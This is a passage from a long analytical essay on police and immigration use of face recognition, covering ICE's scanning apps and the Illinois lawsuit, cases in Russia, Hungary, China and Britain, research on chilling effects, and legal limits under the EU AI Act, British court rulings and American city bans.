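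The government makes a better argument in its privacy analysis of the app. Agents do not know someone's citizenship when they first meet them, and a quick scan could clear a citizen who has no papers. Something like this happened to Jesus Gutierrez, whom agents stopped as he walked home from a Chicago gym. According to the complaint, they accepted that he was a citizen after scanning his face. But they had already handcuffed him and put him in their car, so the scan ended a detention that perhaps should not have happened. Agents also do not need to keep the picture after clearing someone, as the border system shows.

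### A version for local police

In June 2026, Cox obtained a DHS plan to give a second app to local police who help ICE enforce immigration law. *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (Raw Story, 2026) calls the app the ICE Task Force Module and reports that it would go to more than 1,200 departments in 32 states and search 250 million images. Some local police already had access to an ICE face recognition app by then (Anderson, 2026, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*).

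Nate Wessler of the ACLU told Cox that local officers have no training in immigration decisions and that the scans would damage their other work. The second concern involves crime as well as privacy, because a burglary victim without immigration papers may not call the police if she expects the officer who answers to scan her face, leaving the burglar free. An app could also encourage officers to defer to it. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* describes one that displays an instruction either to contact ICE to detain the person or to let them go.

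### The lawsuits at the end of 2026

Illinois and Chicago argued that Congress allows DHS to take biometric data only in limited settings, such as visa applications and border crossings, or from immigrants already in removal proceedings. They also relied on the Illinois constitution, which protects privacy more strongly than the federal one.

The court has not ruled on these arguments. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security* records a September hearing on the government's motion to dismiss. Judge Sara Ellis granted the motion on 30 November, holding that the state and city lacked standing, the right to bring the case. Miller (2026), in *Isabel’s afternoon roundup*, quotes her reasoning that many agents had left Illinois by the time the plaintiffs sued, so any future misconduct was speculative. Ellis added that she "does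 not condone" what the administration did, and gave the plaintiffs until 1 February to try again.

The complaint covered tear gas and warrantless arrests as well as face scans. Ellis advised the plaintiffs to narrow it to policies that agents are actively enforcing and in which the plaintiffs have a direct interest. A case about Mobile Fortify alone might meet that test if agents are still scanning people in Illinois. But Focal News' *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026) reports that the expected return of agents in large numbers never happened.

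Someone whom agents have scanned can more easily show an injury. But to win an order against future scans, a plaintiff in federal court generally has to show that agents are likely to scan them again, which is difficult when agents choose people on the street. An agency can therefore use a tool like this for well over a year before a court decides whether it is legal.

### Immigration enforcement in Britain

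The Home Office has also extended face recognition from crime to immigration status, with tighter written limits. Its policy, published on 8 October 2026, allows live facial recognition for administrative immigration work as well as criminal investigations. According to the Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026), officers must give a specific justification and restrict the watchlist, and they may not act on an automated alert alone.

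Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch said that looking for people suspected of administrative breaches is different in kind from looking for people suspected of criminal ones. The distinction is less clear than that, since knowingly overstaying a visa is a crime in Britain. But the police defended live face recognition to the public mainly as a way to find rapists and violent offenders, and that defence does not cover someone whose paperwork has lapsed.

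Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, warned that a watchlist built from the Home Office's faulty electronic visa records could lead officers to stop people who have the right to be in the country. The policy is too new for anyone to know how well officers follow it.

### Moscow's metro

The best-documented use of face recognition against peaceful protest is in Russia. Moscow officials had promoted the city's cameras as a way to find criminals and missing people. In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison for peaceful protests. Police found pictures of the journey on a public Telegram channel and collected footage from metro stations. They arrested Glukhin in the metro a week after the journey. A court fined him 20,000 roubles (then about €280) for failing to give notice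 of a one-person demonstration involving a "quickly (de)assembled object".

In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to free expression and private life. The Russian government neither admitted nor denied using face recognition. Glukhin could not prove its use directly because Russian law did not require the police to record such searches. The judges inferred that the police had used it from how quickly officers had identified him and from the government's failure to offer another explanation. They held that using such an intrusive technology against a peaceful protester who endangered nobody could not be necessary in a democratic society.

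The ruling did little for Russians, because their country had left the Convention in 2022. Reuters (2023) reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and found that the cameras had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. After the invasion of Ukraine, the police also began to detain known activists in the metro before they could reach a demonstration. OVD-Info, a group that monitors political arrests, counted 141 such detentions in 2022.

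### Hungary's law on banned assemblies

In March 2025, the Hungarian parliament banned assemblies that break the country's restrictions on showing homosexuality to children, which in practice meant Pride marches. Parliament passed the bill the day after the government introduced it. People who attend a banned march can be fined up to 200,000 forints, about €500.

Hungarian police investigating a crime or a more serious petty offence could already send a picture of an unknown suspect to a state forensic institute, which compares it with photographs from official documents. The new law extended these searches to every petty offence, including attending a banned assembly. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and other groups pointed out that this could cover even jaywalking.

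Police banned Budapest Pride, but the city's mayor declared it a municipal event, and on 28 June well over 100,000 people are thought to have marched. In July the police announced that they would not fine the marchers. Hungary is a clear example of a legislature extending face recognition from crime to peaceful assembly, but it is weaker evidence of what police do with such a power. The size of the crowd may have protected the marchers more than any legal safeguard did, and a small march in a provincial town would not have that protection.

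### Xinjiang

Police in Xinjiang, in western China, use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to decide which residents to investigate. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch obtained the officers' phone app and had a security company help reverse-engineer it. The platform combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits. It flags people for lawful behaviour such as using a lot of electricity, giving up a smartphone or avoiding the neighbours.

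The platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64 per cent, to detention camps that the government calls training centres, according to classified government bulletins published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. China describes the campaign as counter-terrorism. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity.

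Many of the known triggers came from phones, registers and officers' notes, so Xinjiang is better evidence about combining records than about face recognition. Face recognition had a more distinct role elsewhere in China. The New York Times reported in 2019 that police in the central city of Sanmenxia had used software 500,000 times in a month to check whether passers-by were Uyghur. Uyghurs, most of whom are Muslim, are the main targets of the campaign in Xinjiang. The checks in Sanmenxia singled people out by ethnicity, without suspicion of an offence.

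### Unrest and camera purchases in China

Individual cases cannot show whether protest leads officials to buy face recognition, or whether the technology then reduces protest. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied both questions in *AI-tocracy*, comparing Chinese prefectures, which are large districts usually centred on a city. They counted 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020, using a database that extracts events from news reports. They also searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases of face recognition.

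Local governments bought significantly more face recognition technology, and more high-resolution cameras, in the quarter after unrest in their area. This suggests that officials saw face recognition partly as a way to control protest.

The effect on later protest is harder to measure, because the places that buy most are the ones expecting trouble. The economists therefore used the weather, since people protest more readily in some conditions than in others. In simplified form, they estimated

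*U*(*p*, *t*) = *a*(*p*) + *b*(*t*) + *βW*(*p*, *t*) + *γW*(*p*, *t*)*C*(*p*, *t*) + error,

where *U* is unrest in prefecture *p* in quarter *t*, *W* is how favourable the weather is to protest, and *C* is how much face recognition the prefecture has already bought. The terms *a* and *b* do the same job as in the study of 268 American cities. If *γ* is negative, good protest weather produces less unrest where the police have more of the technology. Suppose such weather raises the number of incidents from 10 to 14 in a prefecture with little face recognition, but only from 10 to 11 in one with a lot. The technology would then appear to have prevented three incidents.

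Beraja and colleagues found that favourable weather led to less unrest in places that had invested heavily, even after allowing for differences in wealth. They acknowledge that they could not estimate the technology's effect directly. Officials who bought cameras may also have hired more police, so some of the apparent effect of the cameras may be due to the extra officers. Better censorship could also make unrest appear to fall, because the database counts only reported protests. The study is good evidence that Chinese officials buy face recognition in response to protest, and moderate evidence that the technology reduces unrest.

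### Whether the regime or the tool is to blame

Defenders of face recognition can reply that governments, rather than the technology, are responsible for these abuses. Russia and China imprisoned dissidents long before they had the software, and a state that wants to ban Pride marches will find ways to punish the marchers without it. On this view, a democracy with independent courts should not give up a useful tool because dictators misuse it.

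In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest. They found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States. American border officials had photo databases for years while citizens could still decline to be photographed. In February 2025, the people in charge of the photographs withdrew the rules governing them.

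However, a tool can change what the same regime finds worth doing. Few police forces would assign detectives to search a city of more than 12 million people for a man with a cardboard figure so that a court could fine him €280. When a computer does the searching, police can pursue even trivial cases with little effort. The Chinese study supports this point. Every prefecture has the same national government, yet good protest weather led to less unrest in prefectures with more face recognition than in those with less. Differences between regimes therefore cannot explain the gap, though differences between local officials might explain some of it.

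Democracies have also extended face recognition beyond its original purpose. Delhi's police acquired it in 2018 to trace missing children. The Indian Express reported in December 2019 that they had used it to screen the crowd at a rally for the prime minister, looking for people they had filmed at protests. In New Orleans, a 2022 ordinance limited the police to searching for particular suspects in violent crimes. The Washington Post found in 2025 that officers had been receiving live alerts from a private camera network for about two years, and that some of the resulting arrests were for nonviolent offences. The police chief suspended the alerts that April, shortly before the newspaper published its findings.

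Other police forces have kept within their limits or tightened them. Hamburg's police built a database of faces after the riots at the 2017 G20 summit. The city's data protection commissioner ordered them to delete it. A court overturned the order, but the police deleted the database in 2020 because the riot investigations no longer needed it. Detroit tightened its rules after wrongful arrests there, and its police now rarely use the software.

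These examples do not show how often face recognition is extended to new targets, because reporters and campaigners look for abuses, and a system used only as officials promised seldom makes the news. A fair test would list many systems at their launch, record the stated purpose of each, and check their use again five or ten years later. The examples refute the claim that only dictatorships use face recognition on migrants and protesters, but they do not show that every system is eventually used this way.

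The argument about regimes is also less reassuring because governments change. If each new government has a 10 per cent chance of dropping the limits, the chance that at least one of five does so is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent. The damage it could do depends partly on how quickly it can act. DHS began scanning faces in the street about four months after rescinding its directive. A limit in a statute is usually harder to remove than an agency's own rule, but a government with a large enough majority can act even faster than DHS did, as Hungary's did in two days.

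## Whether surveillance deters people from lawful activity

Fear of face recognition may keep some people away from protests even if the government never uses it against protesters. This chilling effect is hard to measure because the people it affects don't turn up. Someone who counts a crowd of 5,000 cannot tell whether another 200 stayed away because of the cameras, the rain or a football match. Solove pointed out that if people's own word were enough, anyone could prove they were deterred just by saying so, but that hard evidence of deterrence will often be impossible to produce. American judges have been sceptical of such claims for similar reasons. The best-known studies of actual behaviour avoid the need to count absent protesters because they use data on what people read and search for online.

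### Wikipedia readers after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had leaked from the National Security Agency, which runs US electronic intelligence. The documents showed that the agency was collecting data from large internet companies. Researchers could then compare people's behaviour before and after the public learned of this surveillance, which was already under way.

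Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, chose 48 Wikipedia articles that matched a US government list of terrorism-related terms, such as "dirty bomb", and counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. Comparing the average before and after would confuse the effect of the leaks with any longer trend, so Penney fitted a separate line to each period:

views(*t*) = *a* + *bt* + *cA*(*t*) + *dm*(*t*) + error.

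*t* counts months, *A* is 0 before the leaks and 1 afterwards, and *m* is the number of months since the leaks. *c* is the sudden change, and *d* is the change in the monthly trend.

Views fell immediately by just under 25 per cent, excluding the article on Hamas, which distorted the totals by drawing over 1.2 million views during the Gaza war of July 2014 alone. Views had been rising by about 41,000 a month, and afterwards they fell by about 26,000 a month. Penney took this decline as evidence of a possibly lasting chilling effect. With the Hamas article included, the immediate fall was more than 30 per cent.

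Other articles lost readers that month too.

| Articles | Immediate fall in views, June 2013 |
|---|---|
| 30 terrorism articles on the more sensitive topics | 26% |
| 23 articles on domestic security | 19% |
| 34 articles on infrastructure | 2% |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% |

Subtracting the general fall leaves about 10 percentage points that might be a chilling effect. The comparison with domestic security articles, such as the one on the Coast Guard, is less clear. After correcting for the similarity of neighbouring months, the falls are 25 per cent for the terrorism articles and 7 per cent for the security articles. Only the terrorism fall is statistically significant, but that does not show that the two falls differ. The gap between them is 18 percentage points. If the groups are independent, Penney's standard errors give that gap a margin of error of about 25 points, so chance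 could explain it.

The long decline is weaker evidence than the sudden fall. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) points out that the study counted only desktop views, while readers were moving to phones. That move was gradual, so it could explain the slow decline but not the sudden fall. The fall may have occurred because some readers were losing interest in terrorism by June, after the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013. Penney also could not tell whether people who stopped reading these articles found the same information elsewhere.

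### Google searches and privacy tools

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2015) used Google's index of search popularity for 282 terms in 11 countries. They asked nearly 6,000 people to rate how likely each search was to get someone into trouble. After the Snowden leaks, searches that raters thought might cause trouble with the US government fell by roughly 10 per cent. Penney quotes a figure of 5 per cent from the same research, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

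The pattern of the fall in searches is stronger evidence of a chilling effect than its size. In the United States, searches that might cause trouble with the government fell, but those that might only cause trouble with a friend did not. Searches also did not fall significantly after the same date in 2012.

The comparison terms are a weakness because they included Google's 50 most popular searches of 2013, some of which became popular because of events after June, such as Nelson Mandela's death that December. A rise in those searches would make the sensitive ones appear to fall by comparison, and the 2012 test could not detect this. However, the fall also appeared when Marthews and Tucker looked only at the five weeks on either side of the leaks, which avoids most of the problem. Discussing an early version of the research, StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) sensibly called the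 claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration", but accepted that there was a small, definite change.

A third study, *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, used Microsoft's search data and other records and found almost no increase in Americans' interest in protecting their privacy. The share of users searching for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points in the first week after Snowden's disclosures. By comparison, the birth of Prince George that July raised searches for the royal baby by 1.5 percentage points in a day. Use of Tor, a network that hides people's browsing, grew by up to 10 per cent, but only for a few weeks.

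These results are consistent with the other two studies, because someone who decides not to look up car bombs need not install anything. But they make it less likely that fear is widespread and lasting. If a chilling effect does fade, it may be because people have learned that nothing bad happens to them, or because they have become resigned to being watched, as Hartzog and Selinger fear.

Whether surveillance deters people from reading about terrorism is also a poor guide to whether it deters them from protesting, because a reader loses little by skipping an article, while a protester may care enough about the cause to accept some risk.

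### What people say they would do

In a vignette experiment, survey researchers describe the same march to two randomly chosen groups, but tell only one that police will use face recognition. If 24 per cent of the group told about face recognition say they would attend, compared with 30 per cent of the other group, the warning has reduced stated willingness by six percentage points. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but their answers may not reliably predict whether they would attend.

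Surveys of what people intend to do can be unreliable. For example, a far larger share of people said they would install a contact tracing app than later did. In the survey of young Londoners that Liberty cites, many of those who said they would avoid events with live face recognition may also not have been planning to attend such events anyway. If only 50 of every 1,000 who said this were planning to attend, the cameras could deter at most those 50, who are probably more committed than the rest.

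*Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* compared people's responses to several hypothetical threats and found that government surveillance and personal legal notices consistently deterred them most. The results help rank the threats, but they don't show how many people would actually change their behaviour.

Recent work has not filled the gap. *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening* describes an experiment about a system that would combine face recognition with government databases. The researchers told some respondents that it could identify people who had joined an "unauthorized political protest". But they measured support for the system, which does not show whether it would keep people from protesting. Storbeck, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) note in *Surveillance experiences of extinction rebellion activists and police*, a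 study of Dutch climate protests, that there is still little research on how surveillance technology affects either activists or police.

Large protests have continued. Aboulafia (2025), in *Surveillance Tech Heightens Chilling Effects for Disabled Protestors*, writes that the United States may have seen more protests than ever that year, and the Budapest Pride march drew a huge crowd despite Hungary's new law. So the threat of face recognition does not reliably stop people who are angry enough, and it may even provoke some to come, but it could still have kept others away. The Chinese evidence on unrest cannot isolate deterrence either, because police with better tools may detain organisers before they reach the street.

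Some people adapt instead of staying away. According to Privacy International's *Facial recognition changes protests*, student protesters in the United States wear masks and keffiyehs to avoid being identified by campus cameras. Counting attendance would not detect this change. Not everyone can adapt this way, since a mask does little to disguise someone who uses a distinctive wheelchair.

### Activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe

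Interviews can reveal changes that headcounts miss. *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (Murray, Fussey and colleagues, 2023) reports on interviews with 32 people in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe, including opposition politicians, journalists and human rights workers. All had experienced government surveillance or strongly suspected it.

Many said they censored themselves. A Ugandan whom television stations had asked to tone down his criticism said he now had to "talk in parables". A Zimbabwean said about a third of their tweets contained material from people who were afraid to post it themselves, some of them inside the government. Others avoided anyone the state might be watching.

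The most serious effect was on trust. Because any colleague might be an informer, one Zimbabwean activist stopped organising large demonstrations and held small ones with trusted friends. Surveillance can shrink a protest even when it doesn't frighten the people who would have joined, because organisers are afraid to invite them.

Murray and colleagues chose people likely to have felt such effects, so their interviews cannot show how common the effects are. The interviews may also understate the harm, since people who gave up politics altogether would be harder to find. The interviewees faced informers, phone monitoring and, in Zimbabwe especially, a real danger of torture or disappearance, so their accounts do not isolate the effect of any one technology. The researchers expect similar effects elsewhere, though to different degrees. They cite British research on protests against fracking,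 where landowners stopped letting protesters camp on their land after the police contacted them.

A Brooklyn imam, quoted by ASIS International, said that some worshippers had decided to pray at home because of a police camera outside the mosque. His testimony bears directly on whether surveillance deters lawful activity, but it is one man's account of what others told him.

### When an average hides the people who stay away

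Murray and colleagues argue that people at the margins of society feel chilling effects most. If so, a study of the whole population could miss them. Suppose a minority makes up 5 per cent of visitors to a town centre, and cameras cut its visits by 40 per cent. Total visits would fall by only 2 per cent, which could be hard to distinguish from the effect of bad weather.

Immigrants and their families have particular reason to worry about shared records. From 2008 the United States introduced Secure Communities in stages, giving immigration officials the fingerprints that local police took from people they arrested. Marcella Alsan and Crystal Yang used the staggered timing to estimate the programme's effects in *Fear and the Safety Net* (2018). They found that Hispanic citizens became less likely to take up food stamps and health insurance, especially if they lived with non-citizens. There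 was little change in "sanctuary" cities, which limit cooperation with immigration enforcement.

This is some of the strongest evidence of a chilling effect, because it records what people did and concerns citizens, who could not be deported. However, the programme also led to many deportations, and people may have feared the deportations more than the fingerprint sharing. Cameras that rarely lead to an arrest might frighten people much less.

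Surveillance may also deter people from seeking medical care. The English health service agreed in 2017 to give the Home Office patients' addresses for immigration enforcement, and the government largely suspended the arrangement in 2018 after doctors and MPs objected that it would deter migrants from seeking treatment. The evidence of deterrence consisted mainly of accounts of frightened patients from charities and clinicians, who could not count the people who stayed away. In the United States, ICE now obtains records from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Comparing how clinic visits changed after that in families with and without immigrant members would show much more about deterrence than another survey.

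### People who feel safer

Cameras may also encourage some people to go out. A woman who avoids the high street at night because a former partner has threatened her might go there if she thinks the police would spot him. Her freedom of movement counts as much as a protester's, so an estimate of the chilling effect has to subtract such gains.

There is little evidence that surveillance reassures people and so encourages them to go out. Many people support live face recognition, but their support does not show that they go out more because of it. A 2005 Home Office evaluation of ordinary security cameras found that people who knew about the cameras worried more about crime than people who did not. Anxious people may have been more likely to notice the cameras, but the result does not support the idea that cameras reassure everyone.

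### Measuring a live deployment

Police could measure the effect on a high street with a trial like the one suggested for crime, but randomising days instead of places. They would use cameras and officers on half the days and officers alone on the other half. Overhead sensors that don't record faces would count the people who came. Sensors in side streets would show whether people were taking another route, and separate counts at a nearby clinic or mosque would show whether they were avoiding places that matter more than shops.

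Police would have to announce the dates at least a week in advance, and the researchers would have to check how many residents had heard about them. Otherwise, finding no effect might mean only that nobody had seen the announcement.

If the number of visitors typically varies by 10 per cent after allowing for the weather and the day of the week, the trial would need about 63 days of operations and 63 comparison days to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5 per cent fall. Detecting a 2 per cent fall would take about 390 of each, which police could spread over several towns. With the Croydon pilot's 24 operations and an equal number of comparison days, a trial could reliably detect only a fall of about 8 per cent or more.

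Counts alone could also miss a deterrent effect, because the total would not change if cameras kept 50 people away and made 50 others feel safe enough to come. The researchers should survey a random sample of residents, with extra young people and members of minorities. They should ask where people went that week, and only then mention cameras. Repeating the survey over a year would show whether any effect faded.

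Protests are harder to study, because no two are alike and police should not scan demonstrators for the sake of an experiment. But a police force that already uses face recognition at protests could publicly rule it out at a random selection of them. Researchers could then compare what share of the people who had signed up for each protest attended. If face recognition deters people, that share should be higher where police had ruled it out.

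## How courts and legislatures have limited face recognition

Judges and legislators have had to limit face recognition without knowing how many people it keeps away from public places. The European Union has banned most live scanning by police. British courts let police forces write their own rules, provided the rules are clear enough. American states and cities have chosen everything from a near-total ban to no rules.

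| Law or policy | What it forbids | Who must approve use | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, live scanning by police | All but three purposes | A judge or independent authority | The same authority, courts and regulators |
| EU, retrospective searches (from December 2027) | Untargeted searches | A judge or other authority, but not for the first identification of a suspect | The same authority, courts and regulators |
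| London's Metropolitan Police, live scanning | Use outside three situations | Senior officers | Courts and the data protection regulator |
| San Francisco | Almost all use by city departments | Nobody can approve it | Courts, if somebody sues |
| Montana | Continuous scanning, and most searches without a warrant | A judge | Courts |
| Detroit | Arrests based on a match, or on a match and a photo lineup | Police supervisors | A federal judge, until 2028 |

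The evidence on how well police obey these limits comes from audits, fines, and searches that continued after a ban.

### The EU's ban on live scanning

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from using AI to identify people remotely and in real time in places open to the public, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or to prevent an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to find suspects in 16 listed kinds of serious crime, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years. The list does not include theft or breaches of court orders, the most common reasons for arrests made with London's face recognition cameras.

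Even then, police need permission from a judge or an independent authority, and they must limit where and when they scan and whom they look for. In an emergency they can start before applying, as long as they apply within 24 hours, the arrangement Liberty wants Britain to copy. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop and delete everything they collected.

The ban is total until a country passes its own law allowing the exceptions. Hesse, the German state that includes Frankfurt, passed one in December 2024. The following July, its police began scanning faces live around Frankfurt's main station, on a judge's order. The Swedish government has drafted a law too. The police rules do not bind Ireland or Denmark, which have opt-outs from parts of EU policing law.

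The best evidence that the ban has changed what police do comes from Prague, where they had scanned travellers' faces at the airport since 2018. The Czech parliament had passed no law to allow this, but the police did not switch the system off until August 2025, six months after the ban began to apply. The Act lets each country decide whether regulators may fine its public bodies, so a police force that ignores the ban may risk nothing worse than a court order to stop.

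### Weaker rules for searching footage later

A search still counts as real-time after a short delay, so police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a minute. But under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, a delay is significant once the person has probably left the place. The ban therefore stops police from identifying people in a crowd on the spot, but not from filming a demonstration and searching the footage that evening. Hungary's searches for people at banned marches may be outside the ban for this reason, although civil-liberties groups argue that the system is fast enough to count as real-time.

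The Act has a second set of rules for retrospective searches. Police will have to get approval from a judge or another authority within 48 hours, and may not search without a link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. However, they need no approval for the kind of search detectives run most often, a first attempt to identify a suspect from facts directly linked to the offence. A detective who has a frame from a shop's camera and no name can run the search without approval, but needs approval to look for a known suspect in a month of station footage.

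Two people will also have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though countries can exempt their police from this.

None of these rules applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, including these rules, to 2 December 2027. The Act as passed in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make existing systems comply. Meanwhile, police must follow data protection law, which allows them to process biometric data only when strictly necessary. In October, Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), an issue of a surveillance newsletter, reported that French police were using footage from 80,000 cameras to identify rioters. Since rioting is a crime, the coming rules might well allow this, but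 the AI Act does not yet require police to seek permission.

### Bridges and the questions of who and where

Parliament has regulated police use of DNA and fingerprints but has never passed a law specifically on face recognition, so the main British limits have come from judges. Ed Bridges, who lives in Cardiff, sued South Wales Police after its cameras scanned him while he was Christmas shopping in 2017 and again at a protest outside an arms fair in 2018.

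In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully. The force's rules gave individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to put the cameras. Officers could list people merely because the force wanted intelligence about them. The force had also done too little to find out whether its software was biased, and had not adequately assessed the risks to people's data.

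Bridges lost on proportionality, however. The judges thought the intrusion on him was slight and refused to multiply it by the number of other people the cameras had scanned. This seems lopsided, because they weighed a benefit to the whole public against the burden on one man, and on that reasoning scanning more people never becomes harder to justify.

South Wales Police did not appeal. It rewrote its rules and later resumed using the cameras, so the case changed the conditions for police use of live face recognition in Britain but did not end it.

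### The High Court upholds the Met's policy

Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, tried to use the Bridges ruling against the Metropolitan Police. Officers had wrongly stopped Thompson near London Bridge in February 2024 and threatened to arrest him. The case revealed that the software had matched him to his brother, who was on the watchlist. *JR of Met's Live Facial Recognition Policy dismissed*, a post on the legal blog Information Rights and Wrongs that quotes the judgment, adds that the brother was on bail for a suspected assault, apparently on Thompson himself.

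The Met changed its policy in September 2024, after the claim began. According to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight support the appeal*, the new version no longer let officers put people on a watchlist as "victims" or as "associates" of somebody else on it. The force also paid Thompson a settlement. The claimants gained both before any judge had ruled.

The new policy allows live face recognition in three situations:

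- at crime hotspots, and at places where missing people are likely to be
- to protect major events and important infrastructure
- where specific intelligence suggests that someone on the list will be at a particular place.

In April 2026 two judges dismissed the claim. According to the press summary of the High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), they distinguished the case from Bridges because the Met's policy, unlike the one in Bridges, sets detailed criteria for who can be put on a watchlist and where the cameras can be used. It also requires senior officers to authorise each deployment after assessing whether it is proportionate, including whether it might deter lawful protest. The claimants objected that officers could choose hotspots partly from "operational experience". The judges read this phrase as meaning the force's collective,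 evidence-based knowledge, not an officer's hunch.

The deeper disagreement was about how much the breadth of a police power matters. Big Brother Watch says the definition of a hotspot covers the vast majority of London. The judges refused to admit the expert reports on the cameras' geographical reach, because the legal question was whether clear rules constrain the police, and a broad power can have clear rules. They also accepted evidence that many busy places do not qualify as hotspots. But under the judges' test, a policy that allowed cameras on most of London's streets could be lawful if its criteria were precise enough, and the Met, which wrote the current policy, can rewrite it.

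The claimants left out several arguments that might have mattered more. They accepted that the police have the power to use live face recognition and did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, perhaps because that argument had failed in *Bridges*. They also did not bring a claim under the equality duty, although one had succeeded in *Bridges*. The ruling therefore does not settle whether scanning 4.2 million faces in a year, as the Met did in 2025, is proportionate, or whether the force has done enough to check for discrimination.

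Carlo said she and Thompson planned to appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*. Big Brother Watch was raising money for the appeal, but no court had ruled on it by early December.

### What the British government proposes

The government accepts that Britain needs clearer law even though the Met won. On 4 November 2026 the Home Office announced plans for a watchdog that could, in extreme cases, ask a court to stop a force using face recognition. Testers independent of the police would have to check systems for bias by age, gender and race. All forces would have to follow a statutory code of practice, and shops and other businesses would get a separate code. The plans would go into the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet put before Parliament by mid-November.

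A specific law would also allow police to use face recognition only when they believe that wanted people could be present in an area. This condition may rule out very few deployments. At the Met's rate of about one correct match for every 1,500 faces, there is a 96 per cent chance that a crowd of 5,000 includes at least one wanted person. The rate would be lower away from crime hotspots, but at a fifth of that rate the chance would still be about 50 per cent. With a watchlist of 15,000 people, officers could honestly believe that someone listed might be on almost any busy street. The condition would rule out more deployments if each watchlist had to be specific to the place.

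The planned law also looks weaker than the EU's on prior approval. The Home Office announced no requirement for a judge or regulator to approve deployments, so Britain would rely mainly on inspecting the police afterwards.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plans but wants much more detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks how officials will measure necessity and proportionality, who will decide whether a technology is effective and acceptable, how the rules will be enforced against businesses, and whether the watchdog will have enough money. He also asks which safeguards will be in the Act and which only in the code. Ministers can usually change a code more easily than an Act.

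EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the framework would cover England and Wales and apply to other public bodies that use biometrics for law enforcement or some kinds of safeguarding. The consultation drew 1,261 online submissions and 588 emails, which the Home Office did not treat as representative of public opinion.

Meanwhile, police use is growing. The government has spent £11 million on tripling the number of live face recognition vans, and the Met planned to put permanent cameras on Oxford Street in December. The Met is also giving 100 officers face recognition on their phones in a six-month trial (Privacy International, 2026). SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported in June that Big Brother Watch had asked the force to stop expanding until Parliament legislates. By the time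 Parliament votes, banning the cameras would mean dismantling a working system, which governments are usually reluctant to do.

### How well British police follow the rules they have

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, has audited five police forces that use face recognition. Its first audit covered South Wales and Gwent, with their consent, according to the ICO's *Executive summary of the South Wales Police and Gwent Police audit report*. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports the overall findings from August 2026, that the forces complied inconsistently and that "significant improvements are still needed". Some had to improve their records of where images came from and who received them, and their checks for accuracy and bias.

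Compliance was better for live face recognition than for retrospective searches, as one would expect if outside pressure works. Courts have examined live face recognition in two major cases, and campaigners stand beside the camera vans and count the stops. Detectives run retrospective searches inside police stations, where the public can't see them.

The bias in the national database's software shows how little a regulator can do when police do not tell it about a problem. The ICO learned of the independent test that found the bias in late November 2025, more than a year after police chiefs did and a week before the public, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and the police. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this "disappointing". Nobody with the power to stop the searches made the police do so, and forces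 are presumably still using the old software, since the Home Office now says that the unbiased replacement will be available for them to introduce from 2027.

Court rulings have not always worked either. Fourteen years after the High Court ruled against indefinitely keeping custody photographs of people never charged, inspectors were still finding images that forces should have deleted, according to Bot Mutiny. Police can search those images, so someone whose picture should have been deleted years ago can still turn up as a possible suspect. The proposed watchdog would have to do better than both the court and the ICO. It could seek injunctions only against violations it knew about, so Webster wants it to have powers of audit and inspection.

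### American bans and how police got round them

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its departments, including the police, from using face recognition. More than a dozen cities followed, including Boston, Minneapolis and Portland, Oregon. Portland also banned its use in shops and other private businesses open to the public.

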